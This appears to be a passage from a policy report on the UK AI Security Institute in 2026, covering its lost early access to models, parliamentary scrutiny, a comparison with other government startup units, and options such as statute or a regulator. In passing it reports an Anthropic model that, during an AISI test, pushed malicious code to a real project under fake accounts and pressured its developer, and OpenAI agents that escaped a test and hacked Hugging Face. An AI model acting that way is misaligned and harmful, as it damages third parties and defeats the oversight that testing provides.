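By 9 September 2026, Anthropic had announced a new model, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described the exclusion as the company's own decision. Anthropic had said publicly that only certain American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners as soon as possible.

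Two weeks later, on 24 September, the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

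American officials wanted their own systems to be secure before partners received the models. This was reasonable, because a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software may find some in American government systems, and officials would want to fix these before anyone else could look for them. But a senior official also told Politico, more bluntly, that the reason was "Because they're American companies". By that reasoning, Britain would always have to wait, however secure American systems were.

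The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American companies could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the Trump administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as part of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain. It is unclear how much British lobbying contributed to it.

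AISI was without access for longer than the 17 days Cavanaugh and Camilleri give, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5.1 on 9 September, 32 days before the Telegraph's story. The reversal only allowed companies to share their models, so they could still refuse.

The dispute weakened AISI, even though it ended well. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that AI companies might refuse to cooperate. The dispute showed that even when a company is willing, its own government can obstruct cooperation. AISI had built good relationships with the companies over three years, but these did not help much once the White House objected. Other governments and companies now know that a single request from Washington can stop the tests.

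AISI can still do useful work without early access. It can test models after their release, study open ones and improve Inspect, its testing software. When Irving left Google DeepMind, he assumed that most technical safety research had to happen inside AI companies, where researchers have more access to the models. He later called this "a bad take". He wrote that some experiments do need a company's full access, but that there is far more room for independent research than he had thought, partly because the companies' own safety teams tend to try similar things.

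AISI's claim to be different from a university or a charity depends most on its early access to AI models. If it finds a dangerous weakness in an unreleased model, the developer can fix it before the public can use the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. They want it to depend less on this work, for example by setting requirements for British firms that check AI systems. Ministers would have to give AISI a broader role, and it would still need enough specialists for its existing work.

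### Answering to Parliament

AISI also annoyed the MPs who wanted to question it. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce. AISI took almost two months to confirm that it would, then suggested a date during the parliamentary recess, when members could not attend. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote, and gave AISI eight days to reply.

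AISI had some excuse for the delay, because in those two months the prime minister, the institute's department and its director all changed, and it may have been unclear who could agree to a meeting. But the delay didn't help AISI, which has no Act of Parliament to protect it and may one day need MPs to pass one. A small unit that relies on the prime minister can easily neglect everyone else. The break-up of DSIT may also make scrutiny harder, since Commons committees mostly follow particular departments and AISI's minister now works for two.

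By late October MPs had another reason to take an interest in AISI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during one of AISI's tests, an Anthropic model acted against a real software project and put pressure on its developer. AISI and Anthropic both investigated, but the incident was embarrassing for an institute whose job is to reduce such risks, and gave outsiders good reason to ask how AISI runs its tests.

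### The letter of 29 November

AISI's most visible success in 2026 was a letter the two directors sent to Burnham on 29 November about AI companies using AI to build their next models. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) reported evidence that this was speeding up AI development. The directors did not know how far it would go. One possibility was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

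The next day Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of other Commons committees question the prime minister. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read out two passages of the letter. In one, the directors warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but added that they were highly uncertain about this. Burnham repeated the caveat, then said recursive self-improvement seemed to have come a lot closer in recent months.

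He proposed four principles for international agreement:

- People must stay in control of AI, which means being able to tell when it is going wrong and to intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly by working inside the companies.
- AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

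Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He asked the companies to work with AISI on new standards and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants the group's members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

It is hard to know how far the letter changed Burnham's mind. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, and the letter is dated the next day. On the Monday, No 10 published its announcement and the letter within about ten minutes of each other. He had clearly planned to speak about AI, and the directors may have written the letter partly for that purpose. Burnham told the committee that his intervention had come from AISI, the companies and conversations with other leaders. He was also worried about cyberattacks. The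 National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and the government suspected that AI tools had helped with a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

The letter is better evidence that Burnham trusts AISI. To warn the public about AI, he could have quoted a famous scientist or a company boss, but he chose to quote his own officials. Irving wrote that much of AISI's influence on policy is out of public view. In his first few days, for example, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The public had seen little of this work before November.

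Burnham's support greatly strengthened AISI in the short term. Four months after becoming prime minister, he was backing it personally, as Sunak had in 2023. He credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset". This will make it harder for a future Conservative government to treat AISI as a Labour project.

His backing also brought more work. AISI must now help write international standards and support other governments, while continuing to test models and do its own research. The Delivery Unit became less effective when it took on too many priorities, and AISI could have the same problem even with more money. It may also find it harder to stay neutral. The directors were careful to tell Burnham how uncertain they were, but politicians and newspapers often leave out such uncertainty. If AI develops more slowly than the directors fear, critics may accuse AISI of helping the prime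 minister frighten people.

Byrne, who had complained about AISI in September, asked Burnham whether the companies would accept his principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about it. Burnham replied that people in the companies had told him governments needed to intervene. He did not mention a law, and his principles are only a starting point for talks. AISI's first deadline is to publish details of the proposed standards by the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

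## What the six units have in common and where they differ

Five of the six units moved, in whole or in part, from the department that founded them to another, and the sixth, the Behavioural Insights Team, left government. All six began with a powerful sponsor and no Act of Parliament to protect them, but some stayed in their founding department far longer than others.

The table gives two intervals for each unit, both starting at its founding. The first ends when the founding head (or the founding chair, if an outsider chaired the unit) stopped leading it inside government. The second ends when the unit first moved to a new department or owner.

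| Unit | Founded | Sponsor | Source of power | Years to founder's exit | Years to first relocation | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister's Delivery Unit | June 2001 | Tony Blair | Meetings at which Blair questioned ministers | 4.0 | 6.0 | Closed in May 2010, later revived |
| Behavioural Insights Team | July 2010 | David Cameron | Trial results, and backing from No 10 and the cabinet secretary | 3.6 | 3.6 | Spin-out in 2014; a charity has owned it since 2021 |
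| Government Digital Service | 2011 | Francis Maude | Spend controls, GOV.UK and the service standard | About 4 | About 13 | Still in government, with much less power |
| Vaccine Taskforce | April 2020 | Boris Johnson | An emergency, a large budget and fast approval by ministers | 0.7 | 1.3 | Absorption in October 2022 |
| Incubator for AI | November 2023 | Oliver Dowden | Engineers who could build tools quickly | Under 2.7 | 0.7 | Absorption into GDS in January 2025 |
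| AISI | November 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Technical expertise and early access to AI models | Not yet | 2.7 | Still in government, now in the Cabinet Office |

Some of these entries involve a judgement. David Halpern kept running the Behavioural Insights Team after the spin-out, so both of its intervals end on the same day. The Vaccine Taskforce counts as having relocated when it became a joint unit of the business and health departments. Laura Gilbert had left the Incubator for AI by July 2026, but the exact date is unclear. Ian Hogarth still chairs AISI, although its first director and two of its research leaders have left their original jobs.

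### How stable the medians are

The median time to the first relocation is just over three years, halfway between AISI's 2.7 and the Behavioural Insights Team's 3.6. Removing any one of the Delivery Unit, the Behavioural Insights Team or GDS lowers the median only to 2.7 years, and removing any one of the other three raises it only to 3.6. The average is much less stable, falling from about 4.5 years for all six units to 2.9 without GDS, which stayed in the Cabinet Office for 13 years.

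The median time to the founder's exit is 3.6 years across the five completed cases. Excluding either the Vaccine Taskforce or the Incubator for AI raises it to 3.8 years. Excluding either the Delivery Unit or GDS lowers it to at most 3.1 years, and possibly well below that, depending on when Gilbert left.

These medians are imprecise because they come from only six units. If the six were a random sample of all startup units, each would have an even chance of relocating sooner than the true median, so the chance that all six fell on the same side of it would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. We could then be about 97% confident that the true median lies between the shortest and longest times in the table, eight months and 13 years. Even this range assumes that the six moves were independent, but a single decision in July 2024 moved both GDS and the Incubator for AI.

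### Four explanations

The loss of its sponsor best explains what happened to GDS. Maude left the Cabinet Office in 2015, and within three years departments had stopped worrying much about the spend controls, even though GDS still had its place in the Cabinet Office, its formal powers and a large budget. This explanation fits AISI least well. Sunak lost office eight months after he opened the institute, but the Labour ministers who took over kept it and gave it more work, and it has now served three prime ministers.

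The Delivery Unit's history suggests that a sponsor's attention matters more than whether the sponsor is still in office. The unit began to lose influence while Blair was still prime minister, once he had less time for it. A sponsor's attention probably matters most for a unit that relies on other people's fear of the prime minister. The Behavioural Insights Team could show a department that a new letter brought in more money, so the team needed less help from Cameron.

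The Delivery Unit is also the best evidence for the second explanation, the loss of the founder. Blair remained its sponsor for two years after Michael Barber resigned, but officials still noticed a sharp drop in the unit's effectiveness. Blair was already distracted when Barber left, so the departure probably sped up a decline that had already begun. The Behavioural Insights Team fits this explanation worst, because Halpern was in charge throughout and the team left government anyway.

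Founders may also leave because their units are losing power. Mike Bracken, who resigned from GDS a few months after Maude left, may be an example.

Losing an outside leader after a few years is fairly normal in British government. *What Explains Agency Heads' Length of Tenure?* (Petrovsky, James and colleagues, 2017) followed the heads of British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. An executive agency is a part of a department with its own chief executive and a service to run, such as issuing passports. Heads who came from outside central government were harder to keep than insiders. The researchers had expected this, partly because outsiders have better job options and may find the public sector more frustrating than they imagined. A change of party or minister did not make heads more likely to leave.

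If founders usually leave, how well a unit replaces them matters a great deal. Neither the Delivery Unit nor the Vaccine Taskforce did this well. AISI did better in 2026, when it found a new director quickly, but it may still lack a scientific leader.

The third explanation is growth in budget and routine duties. GDS is again the best fit, because it struggled to adapt as it grew. But its most generous funding came just after Maude and Bracken left, so it is unclear from this case whether growth or the loss of its leaders caused the damage.

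The Incubator for AI fits this explanation worst, because GDS absorbed it while it was still small. The Vaccine Taskforce also fits poorly, since it was most effective while committing billions of pounds. A big budget does not seem to harm a unit that can spend it without much help from others. GDS and the later Delivery Unit got into trouble when they took on work that depended on several departments.

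The fourth explanation, completion of the task, suits the Vaccine Taskforce best. By late 2022 the emergency purchases were over, and a permanent agency could handle repeat orders. The explanation suits the Delivery Unit worst, because the work of making departments keep the government's promises never ends, and the coalition needed a similar unit within two years of closing the first.

The departure of sponsors and founders therefore helps explain when a unit weakened, but it explains less well why a unit ended. The coalition closed the Delivery Unit as soon as it took office in 2010, years after Barber and Blair had left. Labour moved the Incubator for AI within days of winning in 2024 and merged it six months later. In both cases a new government wanted to reorganise the centre of government. Six units are too few to show how often this happens, but researchers have studied it in much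 larger groups of public bodies.

### New ministers and older public bodies

The closest research, *The Politics of Agency Death* by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, covers UK executive agencies over the same period, 1989 to 2012. It uses survival models, which estimate how an agency's risk of closure at any given time changes with circumstances such as the arrival of a new minister.

They concluded that "politics trumps performance". Ministers tended to make their mark by closing agencies their predecessors had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that relied less on money from the government's budget had some protection from closure.

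These findings match several of the six cases. The coalition ended a Delivery Unit that had a good record in its priority areas, and Oliver Letwin later regretted the decision. The Behavioural Insights Team, which began earning its own income before it left government, has outlasted every prime minister since Cameron. AISI is in a weaker position because it depends on the government for its budget.

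Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, reached a different conclusion about politics. They followed 723 arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that ministers do not direct from day to day, such as regulators and expert committees. Between 1985 and 2008, 420 of these bodies ended. They used budget speeches to place each government on a left-right scale, then measured the distance between the government that had founded a body and the one in power. This distance made no difference to the body's risk of ending. Bodies were somewhat more likely to end under right-wing governments, whoever had founded them.

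The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they cover different kinds of body and measure different things. Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies. When one Labour minister replaces another, the left-right distance barely changes, but the new minister may still want to replace a predecessor's project. James and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to startup units, because each unit is so visibly one politician's project.

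Greasley and Hanretty also found that risk varied with a body's job and legal form. In any given year, a regulator had about half the risk of a body set up to represent groups such as consumers, and one set up to provide expertise had about three-quarters, though this second result was statistically weaker. Executive bodies, which have their own legal identity and usually more staff, had just over half the risk of advisory ones.

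Later evidence also shows that advisory bodies are vulnerable to abolition. O'Leary (2015) examined the coalition's 2010 plan to cut the number of public bodies and found that ministers were five times more likely to choose advisory bodies for abolition or merger than other types. A body's age was also a significant factor, but political turnover was not. According to the Institute for Government's *Abolishing public bodies* (2023), the number of advisory bodies fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 in 2022, because ministers can fairly easily abolish them or turn them into committees inside a department.

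AISI mainly provides expertise and cannot regulate anyone. It is also part of a department, so it has less legal protection than most of the bodies in Greasley and Hanretty's sample. But it is much larger than a typical advisory committee, and closing it would disperse a team of about 200 people.

Startup units seem to have shorter lives than arm's-length bodies. Greasley and Hanretty found that the median age of arm's-length bodies at termination was 10 years, counting mergers, absorption and departures from the public sector as terminations. By that definition, four of the six startup units have ended, after 1.2, 2.5, 3.6 and 8.9 years, a median of about three years.

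That comparison exaggerates the difference because it ignores the units that are still going. A fairer measure divides the number of endings by the total number of years that all the bodies existed:

- For the arm's-length bodies, 420 endings in 5,713 years is about 7% a year.
- For the six startup units, four endings in about 35 years is about 11% a year.
- Without GDS, four endings in about 19 years is about 21% a year.

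Startup units may be one and a half times or nearly three times as likely as an ordinary public body to end in a given year, depending on how one case is counted.

Part of the reason may be where most of these units started. The Institute for Government's *Centre Forward*, by Josh Harris and Jill Rutter, describes how prime ministers organise the staff and units that support them. Only a few long-serving civil servants remember what earlier governments tried. Newcomers from outside tend either to copy the centre they remember from their party's last time in power, even though government has changed since, or to react against what their predecessors did. Incoming prime ministers are often reluctant to prepare and do not always welcome advice.

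The coalition rejected the Delivery Unit as a Labour project in 2010, and 14 years later Keir Starmer brought Barber back as an adviser. A permanent department has a large staff who can explain to new ministers what it does and why it exists, but a unit of 40 people has far fewer who can do this, and its best-known members may have left with the last prime minister.

### What the comparison leaves out

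The six units are on the list because people wrote about them, and journalists, auditors and think tanks tend to cover units that are unusually successful, powerful or controversial. 10DS, a data science unit set up in No 10 in 2019 to work on the prime minister's priorities, is less well known. The Institute for Government mentions its move to the Cabinet Office in a single line. Adding 10DS and similar units could change all the medians, but nobody has a complete list of such units.

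Research on public innovation labs has a similar problem. These labs are small teams that develop and test new ideas inside government, and they often have much in common with startup units. In *Innovation labs in the public sector*, Tõnurist, Kattel and Lember (2017) tried to map them worldwide and to test theories about why governments create them. They identified 35 labs and sent them a survey, then interviewed the managers in depth. Eleven labs responded. This was a sensible way to learn what working labs do, but it reveals little about why labs fail, because a closed lab has no manager to interview.

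Labs are also hard to define. *Innovation labs through the looking glass*, from the OECD's public sector innovation team, notes that the word can mean a room, a team, a set of methods or a block of time. British startup units are easier to identify because ministers usually announce them.

The same fate can also count as a failure or a success. If the spin-out of the Behavioural Insights Team and the absorption of the Vaccine Taskforce count as successes, only two of the four endings look like failures. GDS is hard to classify too, because its founders wanted departments to need it less. A median does not distinguish between these outcomes.

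Causes also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. GDS lost its minister, its head and several other leaders within a few months in 2015. The 2024 election removed the Incubator for AI's sponsor, and the unit moved to a new department the same month. With hundreds of cases, a researcher could compare units that had lost a founder but kept their sponsor with units that had lost both. Among the six, only the Delivery Unit between 2005 and 2007 comes close to such a test, but Blair's attention was fading in those years, so the effect of losing the founder can't be isolated.

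Four explanations are a lot for six cases, since almost any plausible explanation will fit one or two of them well. The cases are more useful for ruling out simple rules, such as the idea that a unit cannot survive without its original sponsor, than for estimating how much each cause matters.

### How AISI differs from the other five

AISI's subject is becoming more important to ministers, which was not true of the other units at the same age. Vaccines mattered most in the Taskforce's first year, and by its third year the emergency had largely passed. Cameron was still interested in behavioural science in 2014, but nobody thought the country's safety depended on it. Burnham told MPs in November 2026 that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for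 global action* (2026). The week before, the Bank of England had warned about risks from the most advanced models.

Other parties care about the subject too. When Anthropic withheld a model from AISI in September, Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised it at Prime Minister's Questions. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham pointed to his decision to give Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI safety, a seat at the cabinet table. Darren Jones, who had been Starmer's minister for delivery, called for an international treaty. A government that closed AISI in these circumstances would have to justify the decision to people well outside its own party.

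The Food Standards Agency is an encouraging precedent for AISI. Labour founded it in 2000, after a decade of food scares, to restore public confidence (Greasley and Hanretty). In 2010 the coalition reportedly considered abolishing it but removed only some of its duties. When companies were later caught selling horse meat as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of a Commons committee linked the scandal to those changes. A minister who weakened AISI shortly before a serious AI incident could expect similar criticism.

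But the growing importance of AI also attracts competitors to AISI. Burnham put his AI Taskforce closer to No 10 than AISI is, and its leaders know startup units well. Patrick Vallance, who had pushed for a separate vaccine team in 2020, chairs it, according to the Cabinet Office. Ollie Ilott, AISI's first director, runs it as director general, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Both men have good reason to value AISI, but they or their successors might still conclude that one AI organisation would be simpler than two. Publicity would not necessarily protect AISI either, since James and colleagues found that it made ministers keener to close agencies they had inherited. On balance, the growing importance of AI makes AISI less likely to be closed but does little to stop it being absorbed into another organisation.

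The connection with national security is a clearer advantage. The Delivery Unit had one customer who mattered, the prime minister. AISI works with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, who would all lose something if it closed. The National Cyber Security Centre has warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, so its need for people who understand the latest models is unlikely to disappear. But secrecy often prevents AISI from publishing its most useful findings. It must ask the public and most MPs to take some of its successes on trust, whereas GDS could point to a website that everyone used.

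AISI also asks little of other departments. It does not approve their spending, rate their performance or tell them to replace their computer systems, so permanent secretaries have few reasons to want it gone. GDS made enemies by doing some of these things, and the Delivery Unit annoyed people before it won them over. Making few demands probably helps AISI survive a reorganisation, when departments lobby to keep some units and get rid of others.

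The disadvantage is that many departments could manage without AISI. When the Behavioural Insights Team left government, HMRC had already seen its methods work and wanted to keep using them. The housing or transport department would hardly notice if AISI stopped testing models, at least until something went wrong. AISI's support therefore comes mainly from No 10 and the security bodies. If Burnham's plan for new standards leads AISI to make demands of other parts of government, it will have more allies who rely on it, and probably more critics.

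AISI's greatest disadvantage compared with the other units is its dependence on foreign companies. Kate Bingham also had to negotiate with American and German firms at the Vaccine Taskforce, but she could offer them large orders, and the contracts bound both sides. AISI can offer expert testing, advice and good relations with the British government, which companies value but don't need. It is also caught between the companies and the growing number of people who want to regulate them. Taylor (2026) calls this position "a delicate path" in *The UK's AI Security Institute*.

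So far AISI has rarely lost access to every company at once. After the reports about Anthropic in September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the previous week. But two weeks later, the White House's request covered both Anthropic and OpenAI.

AISI might survive even with poor access to companies' models. James and colleagues found no link between an agency's performance and its chances of survival, and GDS carried on for years after departments had stopped fearing it. AISI could keep its name, staff and budget while testing only publicly available models. Ministers would then learn about dangerous capabilities at the same time as the public. In a letter published by UK Parliament after a security incident involving OpenAI, a parliamentarian has already asked the government whether the companies' voluntary commitments are still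 sufficient or whether it is considering new legal requirements.

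## The routes open to the institute: statute, regulation, absorption or spin-out

AISI depends on ministers for its existence and on companies for the models it tests, and no single reform would solve both problems. An Act of Parliament could make AISI hard to abolish without obliging any company to share a model. A new regulator could demand models from companies, but ministers could still close AISI as easily as they can now.

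### Staying a unit of the Cabinet Office

Ministers could leave AISI as it is. It would still be able to move quickly, because a minister can give it new work without waiting for Parliament. In 2025, for example, Peter Kyle announced its criminal misuse team in a written statement.

The present arrangement may also keep companies cooperative. A developer takes little risk by letting AISI look for weaknesses in an unreleased model, because AISI cannot fine the company or stop the release. If AISI could do either, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve everything its engineers told the institute.

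*Britain sets AI safety standards*, published by the American think tank CEPA, reports that governments, industry and researchers depend on AISI's evaluations of more than 30 frontier models. The institute also has Conservative support. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, the former Conservative minister Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator but praised AISI as something Britain was doing well (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

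A prime minister who lost interest in AISI could close it with another written statement. AISI has outlasted two prime ministers and a department, but both of Sunak's successors wanted an institute like it, so its survival is a poor guide to what an indifferent prime minister would do. Goodwill also does not guarantee access to models. AISI lost early access to some for at least 17 days in September and October 2026.

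### A wider job in assurance and research

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could do more work that depends less on early access. They start with AI assurance, which means checking independently that an AI system is safe and works as its supplier claims. They estimate that the British industry that has grown up around AISI and the Bletchley summit provides 12,500 jobs and is worth more than £1 billion a year. The government thinks assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies, though that looks more like an ambition than a forecast.

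Under this plan, Inspect could become the industry's standard testing software, which would save new firms the cost of building their own. AISI would also help write the requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, where the government may insist on British suppliers. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that met the requirements, and departments would have a list of approved suppliers.

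Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to take on one or more neglected research subjects with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. One candidate is technology for identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. They think AISI could be an honest broker on such subjects because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

The plan would give AISI more allies, such as electricity companies that relied on its requirements. The main risk, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge, is that AISI would take on too much. They advise AISI against becoming a research funder, for example, but its Alignment Project already gives grants to outside researchers.

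The plan may also depend on early access more than it appears to. Companies value AISI's opinion on how to test AI partly because its staff have seen the newest models first. If staff lost that access, AISI's requirements could soon go out of date.

### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim but did not include a bill. In November 2024 Kyle said that legislation in 2025 would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, but no such bill appeared.

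By the spring of 2026, ministers were stressing other kinds of regulation. In April an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies developed AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under this approach, the medicines regulator handles AI in medical devices and the financial regulators handle AI in banks. Narayan said AISI's role was to build evidence about the risks.

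The following month, another MP suggested that voluntary commitments through AISI were not enough. According to Westminster Brief, the minister again mentioned the point-of-use rules, along with new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Rules for chatbots may protect their users, but they do not help AISI test a model before its release.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. For a while afterwards, ministers sounded more open to new laws. Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne in a letter on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But at Labour's autumn conference he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

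Narayan argued there that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control, because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thought this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains a model on their work without a licence, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. The argument is also irrelevant to AISI, which mostly wants to test models that American companies train elsewhere.

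### What an Act did for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency

ARIA shows how legal protection can help a new and unusual public body. Its main champion was Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, who left No 10 in November 2020, before ministers had introduced the bill to create it. Most startup units would have been in trouble at that point, but Parliament passed the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act in February 2022, and ARIA began work the following year.

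The Act makes ARIA a separate legal body whose staff are not civil servants. Ministers can dissolve it by regulations, but not until February 2032, ten years after the Act became law. Closing ARIA sooner would require another Act of Parliament. A government with a large majority could pass one, but it would have to find time for debates and defend the decision in public.

ARIA also has unusual freedoms. The Act lets it give particular weight to the benefits of research with a high risk of failure, so a failed project is not in itself a sign of bad management. It can recruit outside civil service rules, and it is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and the normal rules on public procurement. Ministers can still give it directions on national security.

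The Act allows ministers to give ARIA grants but does not require them to, so they could leave the agency in existence with very little money. In practice they have been generous, starting with a promise of £800 million.

ARIA's programmes include £59 million for research on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, and about £57 million for research on ways to cool the climate. Such work can take a decade or more to produce results, so it is too early to judge it. ARIA has done well as an institution, and is still a separate agency under Burnham, the fifth prime minister since Parliament passed the Act. But no government has openly tried to close it, so nobody knows how much of this stability is due to the ten-year bar.

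ARIA has faced questions about its independence despite its legal protection. Its chair, Matt Clifford, who helped to design the taskforce that became AISI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to stay on as chair. In a letter to Narayan, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. AISI could face similar questions whatever its legal status, because it recruits from AI companies and its staff may later return to them.

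A similar Act would solve some of AISI's problems. The institute could hire specialists permanently instead of relying on two-year exceptions, and a new prime minister could not close it by announcement. Independence would also make its warnings more credible, because people would be less likely to suspect that ministers had shaped them.

The main objection is that AISI would be further from the prime minister and the security bodies, whose support has helped it most. Burnham quoted his own officials in November, and he might pay less attention to an outside agency. This risk is manageable, since GCHQ has its own Act and nobody thinks ministers ignore it. A more basic difficulty is that AISI needs companies to hand over something valuable, and an Act like ARIA's would not make them do so. ARIA doesn't need to compel anyone, because it gives money to researchers who want it.

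### Ten gaps in the law

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs and which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, wants Parliament to deal with AI companies directly. Its inquiry began on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of four AI companies answered questions next, followed by AISI and senior officials.

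The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety.

| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Harms and acceptable risks | Agreed definitions of which harms and how much risk society will accept |
| Access to models | A legal power to make companies share their models |
| Independent verification | Outside checks on what companies claim about safety |
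| Internal use, training and containment | Enough control over models that companies have not released |
| Evidence before release | A duty to produce evidence of safety before launch |
| Incident reporting | A duty to report incidents |
| Power to stop | A power to restrict or halt the use of a model |
| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards for models that nobody can recall once they are public |
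| Liability and redress | Adequate ways for people to get compensation for harm |
| Whistleblowers | Enough protection for staff who report dangers |

Only some of these gaps involve AISI. A power to demand models would replace the goodwill it now relies on, and someone with its skills would have to check the companies' safety claims. Compensation and whistleblowing are mostly matters for the courts and employment law. The committee thinks no single remedy will be enough and suggests combining targeted rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention.

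The committee agreed its report just four weeks after that first hearing, although it had been taking evidence on AI and work since at least April. The list is therefore more useful as an agenda than as a design for a law. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. To fill the first gap, for example, Parliament would have to settle some of that disagreement.

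### Whether AISI should be the regulator

The committee's summary separates research from decisions about risk, but does not name a body to hold the new powers. The committee notes that AISI "is not a regulator" and wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent on which the institute's work depends. Ministers, informed by research and accountable to Parliament, would decide which risks to accept. This division fits a separate regulator better than one inside AISI, but does not rule out the latter.

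There are good reasons to keep AISI's research separate from regulation. Companies would probably tell AISI less if it could punish them. A regulator must defend its decisions in court, which encourages caution, while researchers need to be free to publish tentative findings. Some of AISI's scientists might also leave if their work became mostly inspection and enforcement.

But Britain has few people who can test frontier models, and AISI and the regulator would compete for them. The regulator could avoid this by commissioning tests from AISI, much as the police send samples to a forensic laboratory. Companies would then know that a bad result could lead to enforcement, so keeping AISI separate from the regulator would preserve only some of the openness they now show it.

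Others have proposed regulators with different remits. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper by Oliver Ritchie, Markus Anderljung and Tom Rachman, recommended a flexible regulator that would oversee only the most advanced AI development. It would work from broad principles about what developers must achieve, instead of detailed rules that could quickly go out of date. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both Houses, called for a new oversight body with real power over the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

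The narrower regulator seems more practical as a first step, because it would deal with only a few companies. But companies may struggle to predict how it will apply its principles, as departments did with the Government Digital Service's standards. A regulator that relies on principles needs staff whose judgement companies respect, which is another reason it would want to hire from AISI.

The biggest objection to any British regulator is that it would have little power over foreign companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself points out that American and Chinese firms make most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could require tests before a company sold a model in Britain, but the company might then launch there late or not at all. The White House might also object, as it did in September. A power to halt an open model would come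 too late once the developer had released it.

Supporters of regulation reply that the present arrangement leaves too much to the companies. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that the case for regulation was sensible in 2024 but relied heavily on what AI might one day do. Since then, Anthropic's Mythos model has found thousands of unknown security weaknesses in software, and the company's owners decided who could use it. Ritchie also cites polls in which up to 89% of the public supported AI regulation. That support may weaken if regulation means that people get new models months after Americans do.

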